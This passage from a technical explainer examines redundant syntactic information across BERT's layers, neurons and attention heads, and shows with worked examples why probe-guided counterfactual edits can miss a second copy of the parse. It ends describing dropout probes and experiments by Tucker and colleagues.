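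| Task | BERT layers within 1% | XLNet layers within 1% | Smallest set, BERT | Smallest set, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2–12 | 1–9 | 290 | 280 |
| Semantic tags | 2–12 | 1–9 | 330 | 290 |
| CCG supertags | 4–12 | 2–11 | 330 | 690 |
| Chunking | 4–11 | 2–8 | 750 | 660 |

On two of the tasks, 11 of BERT's 12 layers each came close to the all-layer classifier on their own. On tasks about whole sentences, however, none of the lower layers came close, and on one of these, which asks whether one text implies another, no single layer did.

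Counting the layers that come within 1% of the all-layer classifier makes the layers look somewhat more interchangeable than they are, because some single layers beat that classifier. On CCG supertags, the all-layer classifier got 90.1%, while layers 7 and 8 each got 91.9% alone, probably because a classifier with 9,984 inputs overfits more easily. Nine BERT layers are within 1% of the all-layer classifier on this task, but only five are within 1% of the best layer.

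Dalvi and colleagues also point out that classifiers can be equally accurate on two layers that encode the information differently. Suppose nouns have a high value in coordinate 12 at layer 4 and in coordinate 500 at layer 8. Classifiers trained separately on the two layers would do equally well, but the one trained on layer 4 would fail on layer 8. Training a new classifier for each layer therefore shows only that the information is available in both. Dalvi and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on one layer works on another, which would show whether the information is available in the same form.

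Since 750 neurons are enough for chunking, Dalvi and colleagues conclude that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any of their tasks. They acknowledge that the 92% includes irrelevant neurons as well as copies. As with the greedy searches described earlier, finding out how many of the leftover neurons are informative would require training a new classifier on them.

Another of their experiments gives a partial answer. To reduce the computation classifiers need, they first found the smallest number of lower layers sufficient for each task, then clustered the neurons in those layers and selected the best of those that remained. For part-of-speech tagging, this left 300 neurons, all from the embedding layer and layers 1 and 2, with an accuracy of 93.9%. The 290 neurons chosen from the whole network had reached 94.3%. A classifier can therefore do nearly as well without layers 3 to 12,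 so the information those layers contain about parts of speech largely repeats what is in the lower layers. However, parts of speech are an easy case, since even the embedding layer, which has no context, gets 89.6%. None of the four tasks involves predicting a position in a parse tree.

### Why neighbouring layers repeat information

The simplest explanation for repetition across layers is the residual stream, which carries information forward unless a later layer actively cancels or drowns it.

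Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much the attention step changes a vector. They split its output, N(h + A(h)), exactly into two parts. One comes from the word's own vector, and the other comes from the vectors of the other words. They then compared the lengths of the two parts:

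r = ||other words|| / (||other words|| + ||own vector||)

On Wikipedia text, r averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 15% in BERT-large. For attention alone in BERT-base, without the residual connection and normalisation, the same calculation gave 85.2%. Attention mostly gathers information from other words, but what it adds is small compared with the vector already in the residual stream.

This fits the similarity that Dalvi and colleagues found between adjacent layers, except that Kobayashi and colleagues found more mixing in the early layers, where Dalvi and colleagues found adjacent layers to be most alike. The feed-forward networks, which Kobayashi and colleagues did not analyse, may explain the difference. A vector's length is also an imperfect measure of the information it carries, because adding a short vector in the right direction could completely change a word's encoded parse depth and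 leave everything else encoded about the word intact.

### Where BERT builds small and large parts of the tree

Layers can repeat information only after it first appears. *Derivational Probing* (2025) locates the layer where it first appears separately for small and large parts of the parse tree. The large part is the set of links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In the telescope sentence, these links run from "saw" to "girl" and "boy", and also to "with" if the girl is using the telescope. The small parts are the links inside phrases such as "the girl" or "with the telescope".

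The method uses the structural probe, but gives it a learned weighted average of all layers up to layer ℓ instead of layer ℓ alone. If S(ℓ) is the share of correct links at that stage and L is the last layer, the expected layer is

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0))

with the sum running from layer 1 to L. This is the average layer at which the improvements occur. If the score is 40% at the embedding layer, rises to 60% at layer 1 and to 80% at layer 4, and then stays there, E is (1 × 20 + 4 × 20) / 40 = 2.5.

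The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, and for all four sentence patterns, the main verb's links had a higher expected layer than the links inside subjects, objects and prepositional phrases. BERT appears to build phrases first, then connect them to the verb. In GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, small and large structures emerged at similar depths.

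An expected layer shows where structure becomes readable but not how long it lasts. The average at layer 12 includes every layer below it, so the probe could still read a link from layer 5 even if BERT had deleted it by layer 6. This is probably why the scores did not fall in the late layers, although they do fall when researchers probe each layer separately. The single-layer results from Dalvi and colleagues are better evidence that grammatical information persists, but they concern labels for words rather than links between them. If later layers keep most of what earlier ones built, the links inside phrases will be readable from more layers than the links of the main verb.

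*Derivational Probing* also compares how BERT builds the syntax tree with how well it handles subject-verb agreement. The test used sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. BERT-base preferred the correct verb form in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In the cases they got wrong, BERT-base tended to build the main verb's links unusually early, while BERT-large tended to build them unusually late. The paper infers that there is a best time for this step, but the evidence is weak because there were only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two patterns point in opposite directions.

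### Attention heads

Attention moves information between words, so it is another place where a model could handle the same syntax more than once. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. For every word, a head assigns a weight to each word in the input and collects information from them in proportion to those weights.

Early evidence suggested that attention heads were redundant. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that removing a single head from BERT usually has little effect on its accuracy. In a translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads in one set, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved. But these tests removed only one head at a time. If two heads do the same job, removing both may hurt performance even though removing either one alone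 does not.

Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, compared the attention patterns of all 144 heads in BERT-base. Heads in the same layer and in neighbouring layers were the most alike, much as Dalvi and colleagues found for neurons. Nearly the same pattern of similarities appeared when the team fed BERT random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no grammar, so much of the similarity must come from something else. Bian and colleagues suggest that many heads put most of their weight on the markers that open the input and separate its passages. Two heads with similar weights therefore do not necessarily perform the same syntactic function.

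Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested syntax directly in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*. They used Universal Dependencies, where a preposition depends on its noun. In "He sat on the chair", the obl edge links "sat" to "chair", and the case edge links "chair" to "on". An attention head could follow the obl edge, or it could follow the two-step path obl+case and connect "sat" directly to "on".

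For each type of edge or path, Sashida and colleagues counted how often a head's strongest weight connected the right pair of words, and reported the best head's score. For BERT, they counted connections in either direction. The table shows three of the nine comparisons for BERT-large, which has 384 heads. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of two-step paths whose end points are adjacent words.

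| Path | Example | First edge alone | Two-step path | Adjacent end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obl+case | sat → chair → on | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.48 |
| nmod+case | head → firm → of | 0.378 | 0.858 | 0.85 |
| conj+cc | missed → one → and | 0.490 | 0.594 | 0.42 |

The two-step path scored higher than its first edge in seven of the nine comparisons. Sashida and colleagues conclude that language models have two partly overlapping routes to the same structure, and that studies of single edges miss one of them.

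Word order explains some of this. A head that always attends to the previous word would score 0.85 on nmod+case, about the same as BERT-large's best head. It would score only 0.48 on obl+case, so word order is a weaker explanation for the 0.688. Sashida and colleagues recalculated the scores without adjacent words, but only for three newer models, not BERT. In GPT-2 XL, the score for obl+case fell from 0.711 to 0.566, still above the 0.407 for obl alone. For nmod+case, the advantage over nmod alone disappeared.

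The interpretation of a high obl+case score also depends on the annotation scheme. In Stanford Dependencies, "on" attaches directly to "sat", so the two-step path is a single edge. A high score could mean that BERT has a second route, or just that its attention heads follow a tree closer to Stanford's.

To find out whether the models use these heads, Sashida and colleagues flattened them. They made a head spread its weight evenly over the preceding words, except for the weight on the first token, which they left alone because models of this kind often park a lot of attention there. They did this to the 10% of heads with the best scores for obl, to the 10% with the best scores for obl+case, and to both sets together. One test, BLiMP, asks a model to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The other, LAMBADA, asks it to predict the last word of a passage. These are the drops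 in accuracy for GPT-2 XL, in percentage points:

| Flattened heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Best for obl | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Best for obl+case | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All of these drops were larger than those from flattening equal numbers of random heads. Flattening both sets together also lowered scores by more than the two separate drops combined (6.16 points on BLiMP and 29.87 on LAMBADA), even though some heads belong to both sets. One would expect this if each set could partly compensate for the loss of the other. But the combined set is also larger than either set alone, and damage to a network can grow faster than the number of damaged heads.

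The damage also may not be syntactic. A 25-point drop in predicting the last word of a passage suggests that the obl+case heads do much more than link verbs to prepositions. Some may attend to the previous word, which could be useful for almost anything.

Sashida and colleagues flattened heads in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, but not in BERT. For BERT, they show only that some heads' weights line up with single edges and others with two-step paths. It is still unknown whether BERT depends on either kind of head.

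### Does dropout cause redundancy?

The residual stream explains why neighbouring layers are similar, but not why information is spread so widely within a layer. One possible cause is dropout, which sets a random share of a network's values to zero at each training step. BERT's standard dropout rate is 10%, applied both to the attention weights and to what each sublayer adds to the residual stream. If a sublayer stores information in one coordinate of its output, dropout deletes it 10% of the time, but if it stores copies in two coordinates, dropout deletes both only 1% of the time. Training with dropout should therefore reward a model for storing information more than once.

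*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, mentions dropout in attention as one possible reason for redundant heads. Bian and colleagues tested this by training BERT from scratch with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. They measured the similarity between heads in two ways and got different results. When they compared two heads' full attention patterns for a sentence, the heads became steadily more alike as dropout increased. When they compared the heads word by word, the heads became more alike up to a rate of 20%, then less alike, and then more alike again at the highest rates. Dropout in the hidden layers had a larger effect than dropout in attention, which does not fit the original suggestion very well.

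In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT-base on ten billion tokens of web text, both with the standard 10% dropout and without dropout. They measured how well the models predicted masked words, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Dropout didn't improve performance on any of these tasks. They tested knowledge of grammar only on Pythia models, which predict the next word.

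Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to edit facts in the two versions of BERT, one with dropout and one without. MEND, which changes the model's weights, worked slightly better on the version without dropout. ReFT, which changes the model's vectors instead, worked equally well on both. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make it harder to change them all through the weights. The MEND result fits this idea, but the difference is small and could have other causes. If the copies were also in the vectors, one might have expected ReFT to work less well on the dropout version too.

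They examined facts rather than parse trees, and they did not measure redundancy itself. A direct test would take two BERT models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, and train new probes for parse depth on random subsets of each model's coordinates. If dropout causes the redundancy, probes on small subsets should predict parse depth less accurately in the model trained without dropout.

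Dropout is unlikely to be the only cause. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found that in a range of trained networks, any large enough random subset of a layer's neurons does about as well as the whole layer. The size needed depends on the task, and the degree of redundancy depends largely on the training data and on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Dalvi and colleagues attributed general redundancy to models having more parameters than they need and to other training choices, but they did not test this by varying either.

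## How a probe settles on one copy, and why edits made through it can fail

Redundancy can cause problems when researchers use a trained probe to edit a vector and then check whether the model's output changes. Tucker and colleagues explained why in 2022. Suppose a layer of BERT produces vectors in which two identical blocks of coordinates both encode the parse. A probe needs only one block, so training may give the first a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. If BERT's later layers use only the first block, an edit made through the probe will change only the second and won't affect the output.

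An edit made through the probe follows the probe's gradient, which measures how the probe's output responds to a small change in each coordinate. The gradient is zero for coordinates the probe doesn't use, so the edit changes the second block and leaves the first alone. The probe then outputs a different parse, but BERT's output stays the same. A researcher would conclude that BERT doesn't use the parse. This is a false negative under Tucker and colleagues' definition, because changing the first block would change BERT's output.

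A probe can in principle put all its weight on one copy, but real probes don't necessarily do so. Whether they do depends on how similar the copies are and how researchers train the probe.

### Identical copies

In the earlier example, two coordinates, x1 and x2, are both 1 if "with" attaches to the verb and both −1 if it attaches to the noun. A linear probe outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, so its output depends only on the sum of its weights. The training procedure determines whether the weights are (1, 0), (½, ½) or even (3, −2), which all give the same output.

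Probes are often trained with an L2 penalty, which is based on the sum of the squared weights. Here that sum is 1 for (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½), so the penalty favours the even split. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, note that with this penalty, k identical inputs get equal weights, each 1/k of what one of them would get alone. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead, and favours solutions in which many weights are zero. That sum is the same for (1, 0) and (½, ½), so the L1 penalty doesn't determine how weight is split between exact copies. For inputs that are very similar but not identical, Friedman and colleagues report that it tends to pick one and ignore the rest, which is the situation in the two-copy argument.

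Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent changes w1 and w2 by the same amount at every step, because their inputs are the same, so the gap between them never changes. A probe that starts at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), but one that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1). Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, prove the general version for least squares with more weights than training examples:

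final weights = smallest solution + unseen part of the starting weights

The smallest solution is the one with the lowest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data. The unseen part is the portion of the starting weights that has no effect on the output for any training example. A start at zero has no such part, so it leads to the smallest solution. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this much. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) proves that fully connected linear networks are also biased toward the smallest solution when they start very close to zero.

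The more copies there are, the smaller the starting weights must be for the probe to weight the copies almost evenly. If the starting weights are random numbers between −0.04 and 0.04, two identical copies end up with weights between 0.46 and 0.54, which is nearly even. With 768 identical copies, an even split would give each a weight of only 0.0013, so the random starting values dominate the result. A gradient edit can then reverse the probe's output from 1 to −1 while all 768 coordinates, which began at 1, stay between about 0.8 and 1.2. Their average falls only to 0.994, so the output of a model that uses this average would hardly change. A small random start therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe uses all the copies sensibly, although real coordinates are not exact copies, and training on their small differences would gradually remove the random part.

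### When one copy is cleaner

Copies in a real network probably differ in quality. Let y be 1 or −1, and let x1 and x2 both equal y plus independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for x1 and 0.3 for x2. The least-squares weights solve

1.01·w1 + w2 = 1

w1 + 1.09·w2 = 1

where 1.01 and 1.09 are the averages of x1² and x2². The solution is w1 = 0.09/0.1009 = 0.892 and w2 = 0.01/0.1009 = 0.099. The noise in x2 has nine times the variance of the noise in x1, so x1 gets nine times the weight, although each coordinate alone predicts y almost perfectly.

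Now take the vector (1, 1), for which the probe outputs 0.991, and edit it by plain gradient descent until the output is −0.991. The gradient of the output is just the pair of weights, so x1 moves nine times as far as x2:

(1, 1) − 2.461 × (0.892, 0.099) = (−1.20, 0.76)

A value of 0.76 is ordinary for x2 when y is 1, so the output of a model that uses only the sign of x2 doesn't change. To make x2 negative, the edit would have to continue until x1 fell below −8, far outside its normal range.

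The edit may still change the output of a model that uses both coordinates. If the model outputs the sign of v1·x1 + v2·x2, with positive weights, the edit fails only when v2 is more than about 1.6 times v1. In general, an edit along the probe's weights w changes the output of a linear model with weights v in proportion to v · w. So the experiment tests whether the model uses a direction that overlaps with the probe's.

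BERT's later layers were not trained to predict parse trees, so what counts as noise for the probe may be useful to them. This could explain why a model would rely more on the noisier copy. For instance, x2 might encode both the attachment of "with" and something about the meaning of "telescope" that helps to predict a masked word.

The next table compares the least-squares probe with four others on the same data. One uses an L2 penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. Another starts with its weights at zero and stops training early, before they separate.

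| Probe | Weights | Mean squared error | Accuracy | Edit of (1, 1) ends at | Does x2 change sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.892, 0.099 | 0.009 | over 99.99% | (−1.20, 0.76) | No |
| x1 only | 0.990, 0 | 0.010 | over 99.99% | (−1, 1) | No |
| L2 penalty | 0.592, 0.343 | 0.018 | over 99.99% | (−1.37, −0.37) | Yes |
| Stopped early | 0.516, 0.451 | 0.022 | over 99.99% | (−1.13, −0.86) | Yes |
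| x2 only | 0, 0.917 | 0.083 | 99.96% | (1, −1) | Yes |

These probes have nearly the same accuracy, because accuracy measures how well a probe predicts the label from the information it uses and doesn't reflect the information it ignores. But the two probes whose edits fail have lower mean squared error than the three whose edits work. For this model, a researcher who chose the best-fitting probe would choose one of those two.

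Stopping early works because gradient descent learns what the copies have in common about 40 times as fast as it learns which one is better, so the probe's weights on the copies rise together at first and separate much later.

### Structural and non-linear probes

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe reads many directions at once, but it can still miss a second copy of the parse, because encoding a tree even once takes many directions. If a word vector contains the same 64-number code for the parse twice, a matrix B with 64 rows can read the first copy, the second, or their average, and predict exactly the same distances.

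The output of a probe matrix B with 64 rows doesn't depend on at least 704 of the 768 dimensions. For the depth version, the gradient of the predicted depth ||Bh||² is 2BᵀBh, a combination of the rows of B, so an edit along this gradient stays within the 64 dimensions that the probe uses. A higher rank allows the probe to use both copies but doesn't ensure that it will.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) found that the probe usually needed a subspace of 19 to 263 dimensions for each task. Even the largest of these leaves 505 dimensions, which is enough room for a second copy.

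Non-linear probes can read more kinds of encoding, but they may still rely on just one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial data with 50 coordinates, each enough to predict the label. A single threshold separated the two classes in the first coordinate, while each of the other 49 required four thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands. They also rotated the data at random so that the simple feature was not a single input.

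The networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers shuffled its values between examples, performance fell to chance, but shuffling the other 49 features did not change performance. The networks still preferred the simple feature when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) made the result more rigorous. Such networks are close in size to small non-linear probes.

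Longer training may not lead a probe to use another copy. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that a few prominent neurons govern the behaviour of a two-layer network that starts from small weights, and suggests that training to a very small loss may strengthen the simplicity bias. More data may not help either. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that as data increases, networks switch to a more complex feature only when the better predictions justify the added complexity. A complex copy of information that the network already reads perfectly would not improve its predictions, so by this argument the network would never switch to that copy.

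If BERT encodes the parse in both a simple and a complicated form, a non-linear probe could therefore settle on the simple one. But none of these studies tested parse probes, and the copies in BERT may be about equally simple. If the copies are identical, the earlier result also applies to non-linear probes. Training changes each first-layer unit's weights on the two copies by the same amount, so the initial difference between them remains.

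### Representation directions and probe directions

The two-coordinate example also shows that a probe can read a feature along a different direction from the one along which the vector stores it. When y changes sign, the vector moves along (1, 1) on average, but the least-squares probe reads along (0.892, 0.099), which is 39 degrees away. If all 768 coordinates of a vector held a copy and a probe read only one, the angle would be 88 degrees.

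Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study this difference in general. They assume that a vector is a sum of features,

h = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zm·am

where zi is the value of feature i and ai is its representation direction. A linear probe with weights bi recovers the feature if bi · h is always close to zi. For this, bi · ai must be close to 1, and bi · aj must be close to 0 for every other feature j. Nothing requires ai and bi to point the same way.

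The researchers prove that the two can be almost orthogonal, that is, almost at right angles. They start with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1: one vector ci for each feature, and two extra vectors, a* and b*. They then set

ai = ci + λa*

bi = ci + λb*

The extra parts hardly affect the dot products, so bi · ai is still about 1 and bi · aj about 0. But they make ai and bi longer and increase the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is about 1/(1 + λ²), so λ = 10 gives an angle of more than 89 degrees.

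The theorem assumes that the features combine linearly, that only a limited number are active at once, and that the vector has enough dimensions. For up to 766 features, 768 dimensions are enough, because the ci, a* and b* can all be exactly orthogonal. When there are more features than dimensions, the number of dimensions the proof requires grows with (1 + λ)⁴, a factor of more than 14,000 when λ is 10.

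The two directions can be nearly orthogonal only if the vectors are also long. Garg and colleagues prove that if no ai or bi is longer than γ, the cosine between ai and bi is at least (1 − ε)/γ², where ε is the largest error allowed in reading a feature. If every vector has length at most 1, the two directions must converge as ε goes to zero. The theorem shows that nearly orthogonal directions are possible, but not that BERT has them.

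Moving h along a feature's representation direction affects every accurate linear reader of that feature about equally, since each has a dot product of about 1 with ai. In the example, subtracting (2, 2) from (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), which reverses both copies. Moving h along one probe's weights is certain to change that probe's reading, but may not change the others. This difference may help explain why Antverg and Belinkov changed BERT's output most often with coordinates ranked by differences between averages. Averages are easy to calculate for singular and plural nouns, but it is less clear what to average for an entire parse tree.

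### Editing the parse of an ambiguous sentence

The two-copy argument was a response to a method from the year before. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues introduced counterfactual edits to find out whether BERT uses the syntax that probes detect. The method works as follows:

1. Run an ambiguous sentence through the first layers of BERT and save the word vectors, z.
2. Choose one of the sentence's valid parse trees as the target, and make a copy of the vectors, z′.
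3. Use a trained probe to predict the tree from z′ and calculate the loss, L(f(z′), p), where f is the probe and p is the target tree. With a distance probe, the loss is the average gap between predicted and target distances.
4. Adjust z′ to reduce the loss, leaving the probe's weights as they are.
5. Repeat until the loss has not improved for 5,000 steps, then run the remaining layers on z′.

Doing this for both parses tests whether BERT uses the parse. If it does, the two edits should push the output in different directions. If any disturbance of the vectors would change the output, the edits should have similar effects. Both parses are valid readings of the sentence, so these edits differ from adversarial attacks, which force a model into a wrong answer.

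The researchers tested a version of BERT-large that predicts masked words and a BERT model further trained to answer questions. Each model has 25 sets of vectors, counting the embedding layer. For every layer, they trained four probes: a depth probe, a linear distance probe, a two-layer distance probe, and a three-layer distance probe. All of them recovered syntax well from both models.

Each model got two sets of ambiguous sentences. For the masked-word model, the parse determines which words fit the blank. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", "were" fits if the woman saw both, while "was" fits if "the dog" starts a new clause. For the question-answering model, the parse determines the answer. The table shows the results for the three-layer distance probe.

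| Model | Example | Sentences | Difference between the two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | 243 | Plural parse favours plural verbs, layers 4–21 |
| Masked-word | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | 60 | Adverb parse favours adverbs, layers 5–19 |
| Question-answering | The tall men and poor women who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | 192 | No consistent difference |
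| Question-answering | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | 144 | No consistent difference |

In the second example, an adverb such as "immediately" fits if the vet ran, and a pronoun such as "she" fits if the dog scratched the vet. The differences in the masked-word model were statistically significant at the 1% level. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such long runs of layers with effects in the right direction, even with 25 layers tested. The edits also moved the output away from its original value. The plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14, among others, and the adverb parse raised the probability of adverbs in layers 4 to 13.

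The multi-layer distance probes worked better than the linear one, and the depth probe had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the masked-word model uses a distance-based representation of syntax. They also warned that preferring simple probes may be misguided if more complex ones are better at finding what a model uses.

In the question-answering model, the choice of layer affected the output more than the choice of parse did, and no other probe did better. The researchers took this as a sign that the model may not use the syntax the probes detect, though they acknowledged they could not prove it.

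### What the null result could mean

The simplest explanation is that the question-answering model doesn't use the parse for these questions. It might follow a shortcut, such as starting its answer at the first suitable noun. Tucker and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that training on a specific task makes a model's representations less like human ones.

To support this reading, they checked the edited vectors and found that the probe did recover the intended trees. But this check cannot rule out a second copy. In the two-coordinate example, the probe's output also changes exactly as intended, while the model keeps using x2. A second copy could easily have existed, at least in the smaller model the same group studied in 2022, because the split-half test found even more overlap in their question-answering version of BERT-base than in the original.

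A better check would use a probe that wasn't used to make the edit. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) did this for BERT with a simpler property, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The study edited vectors with one set of non-linear probes, then evaluated the edits with probes trained on different sentences. Its completeness score is 1 if the evaluation probe assigns all probability to the new value and 0 if it assigns all probability to the old one. Three kinds of gradient-based edit scored between 0.73 and 0.89 in the final layer.

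An edit made through one probe usually changes the output of another probe too. This is some evidence against false negatives, but two probes trained in the same way may rely on the same copy. In the two-coordinate example, a second least-squares probe would have the same weights as the first, so it would also register the edit. A stricter check would train the second probe only on directions that the first ignores.

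The edits that Canby and colleagues tested also changed properties they were not meant to change. Selectivity, which is 1 if an edit leaves other properties intact, was only 0.37 to 0.40 for the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb, which the edits did not target. Positive results therefore also need care, because an edit may change the output through something other than its target.

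The effect of an edit also depends on the optimizer. The two-coordinate example assumes plain gradient descent, but the 2021 experiments used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. Adam would move x1 and x2 about equally, despite their unequal weights, and end near (−1, −1). A noisier copy might therefore not be enough to explain the null result. However, Adam cannot move a coordinate that has no effect on the probe's output, and it moves a copy in the wrong direction if the copy's weight has the wrong sign. In the example with 768 copies, where almost half of the weights are negative, Adam would leave every coordinate at about 0.87 or 1.13.

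The model might also read both copies and need only one. Suppose it starts its answer with "the tall men" whenever either copy of the parse supports that answer. If both do, changing only one has no effect, even though the model uses both. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that it causes counterfactual experiments on neural networks to systematically miss real causes. A probe that reads only the model's preferred copy would not solve this problem, because the edit has to change both copies at once.

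The masked-word results are another reason for caution. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect on a model that responded to edits made with the distance probes, even though depth and distance describe the same tree (a word's depth is its distance from the root). The model may use distance and not depth, as the researchers concluded. But the depth probe may instead have settled on a copy that the later layers don't use, in which case the paper reports a false negative for a model that does use syntax.

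## Dropout probes: training a probe to read every copy

A probe can ignore a second copy of the parse because the first is enough to do well in training. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues tried to fix this by putting a dropout layer in front of the probe. The layer sets a random share of the 768 coordinates to zero, with a new mask for every training batch. A probe that relies on one copy often loses it, so training favors probes that read several. BERT's own training also uses dropout, which would favor storing several copies for the same reason.

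The researchers started with the idea of training many separate probes, each on a different subset of coordinates. As a group, these probes would have to use every informative coordinate. A single probe with a changing dropout mask on its input approximates the group with less computation. The researchers use the three-layer ReLU probe described earlier. They switch dropout off when they edit a vector, so the gradient reaches every coordinate the probe has learned to use.

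### Why dropout spreads the weight

For a linear probe, the effect of dropout has an exact formula, which Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, derives. Let φ be the dropout rate. Dropout multiplies each coordinate x_j by a random number that is 0 with probability φ and 1/(1 − φ) otherwise. The scaling keeps the average of this number at 1, and its variance is φ/(1 − φ). Since the masks for different coordinates are independent, the expected squared error for one word is

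(y − Σ w_j·x_j)² + φ/(1 − φ) · Σ w_j²·x_j²

The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the second is the variance that the masks add to the output. Averaged over all words, the second term penalizes each squared weight in proportion to the mean square of its coordinate. Coordinate j contributes w_j·x_j to the output, so the penalty discourages large individual contributions. For a given total, the penalty is smallest when many coordinates each contribute a little.

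The random masks make every training step noisy. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), training still tends towards the minimum of the penalised error once the noise averages out.

In the two-copy example from the previous section, x1 and x2 both equal y plus noise, and their mean squares are 1.01 and 1.09. At a dropout rate of 0.4, φ/(1 − φ) is 2/3, so the equations for the weights become

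1.01 · (5/3) · w1 + w2 = 1

w1 + 1.09 · (5/3) · w2 = 1

The solution is w1 = 0.397 and w2 = 0.332. The cleaner copy now gets 1.2 times the weight of the noisier one, compared with nine times without dropout. The table shows the results at other dropout rates for an edit that starts at (1, 1) and continues until the probe's output is the negative of its starting value.

| Dropout rate | Weights | Edit of (1, 1) ends at | Does x2 change sign? |
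|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.892, 0.099 | (−1.20, 0.76) | No |
| 0.1 | 0.588, 0.340 | (−1.37, −0.37) | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.397, 0.332 | (−1.16, −0.81) | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.091, 0.083 | (−1.08, −0.91) | Yes |

Even 10% dropout is enough to reverse both copies here. Dropout's penalty also makes equal weights the only minimum for identical copies, so training eventually closes any gap left by random starting weights, even with 768 copies.

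If all coordinates have the same mean square, the dropout penalty is an ordinary L2 penalty, as Hastie points out. An L2 penalty is the same in every direction, so dropout would also spread weight over copies that lie along combinations of many coordinates. The two penalties differ when coordinates have different scales. If one copy's values are a tenth the size of another's, a probe needs ten times the weight to get the same contribution from it. The L2 penalty for that copy is then 100 times as large, while the dropout penalty is the same for both.

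The linear case is only a guide to what dropout tends to do in the three-layer probe, because the probe has two ReLU layers and the results don't carry over exactly. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that the formula is exact for linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression, where the penalty also weakens as predictions become more confident.

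### A copy that dropout hides

Tucker and colleagues argue that a probe that uses every coordinate informative about syntax must also use the ones the model uses. Dropout doesn't quite produce such a probe, because it makes some encodings harder to read.

In the distributed case from the background section, the first coordinate is a large unrelated number, s, and the second is s + 1 for the verb and s − 1 for the noun. Subtracting the first coordinate from the second cancels s, but not when a mask deletes either one. If s is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40, the best linear probe at 40% dropout has tiny weights, and its output on full vectors contains 16 times as much noise as signal. It would be right about 52% of the time, while a linear probe trained without dropout would always be right.

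So dropout favours copies that survive the loss of some coordinates. If BERT's later layers depend on a more fragile encoding, a dropout probe may miss it, and an edit made through the probe may leave it unchanged.

### The experiments on BERT

Tucker and colleagues tested four models. Three came from the split-half test: the original masked-word BERT-base, its question-answering version and its natural language inference (NLI) version. The fourth was a second NLI model. The first NLI model was trained on MNLI, a standard dataset, and the second was also trained on HANS, whose sentence pairs expose models that rely on common shortcuts.

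The researchers trained depth and distance probes on the Penn Treebank for every layer of each model, using five random seeds. For the question-answering model, they tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The baseline was an ordinary probe, with a dropout rate of 0. That makes about 1,200 probes for this model, or 40 hours on a single graphics card at two minutes per probe.

They then edited the vectors towards each parse with the gradient method from 2021. An edit stopped when the probe's loss on the target parse fell to a chosen value, so a lower value meant a longer edit. These were the ambiguous sentences for the first two models:

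| Model | Suite | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | Coordination | 243 | The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall. |
| Masked-word | NP/Z | 150 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. |
| Question-answering | Coordination | 256 | The stranger saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall? |
| Question-answering | Relative clause | 192 | The women and the men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? |
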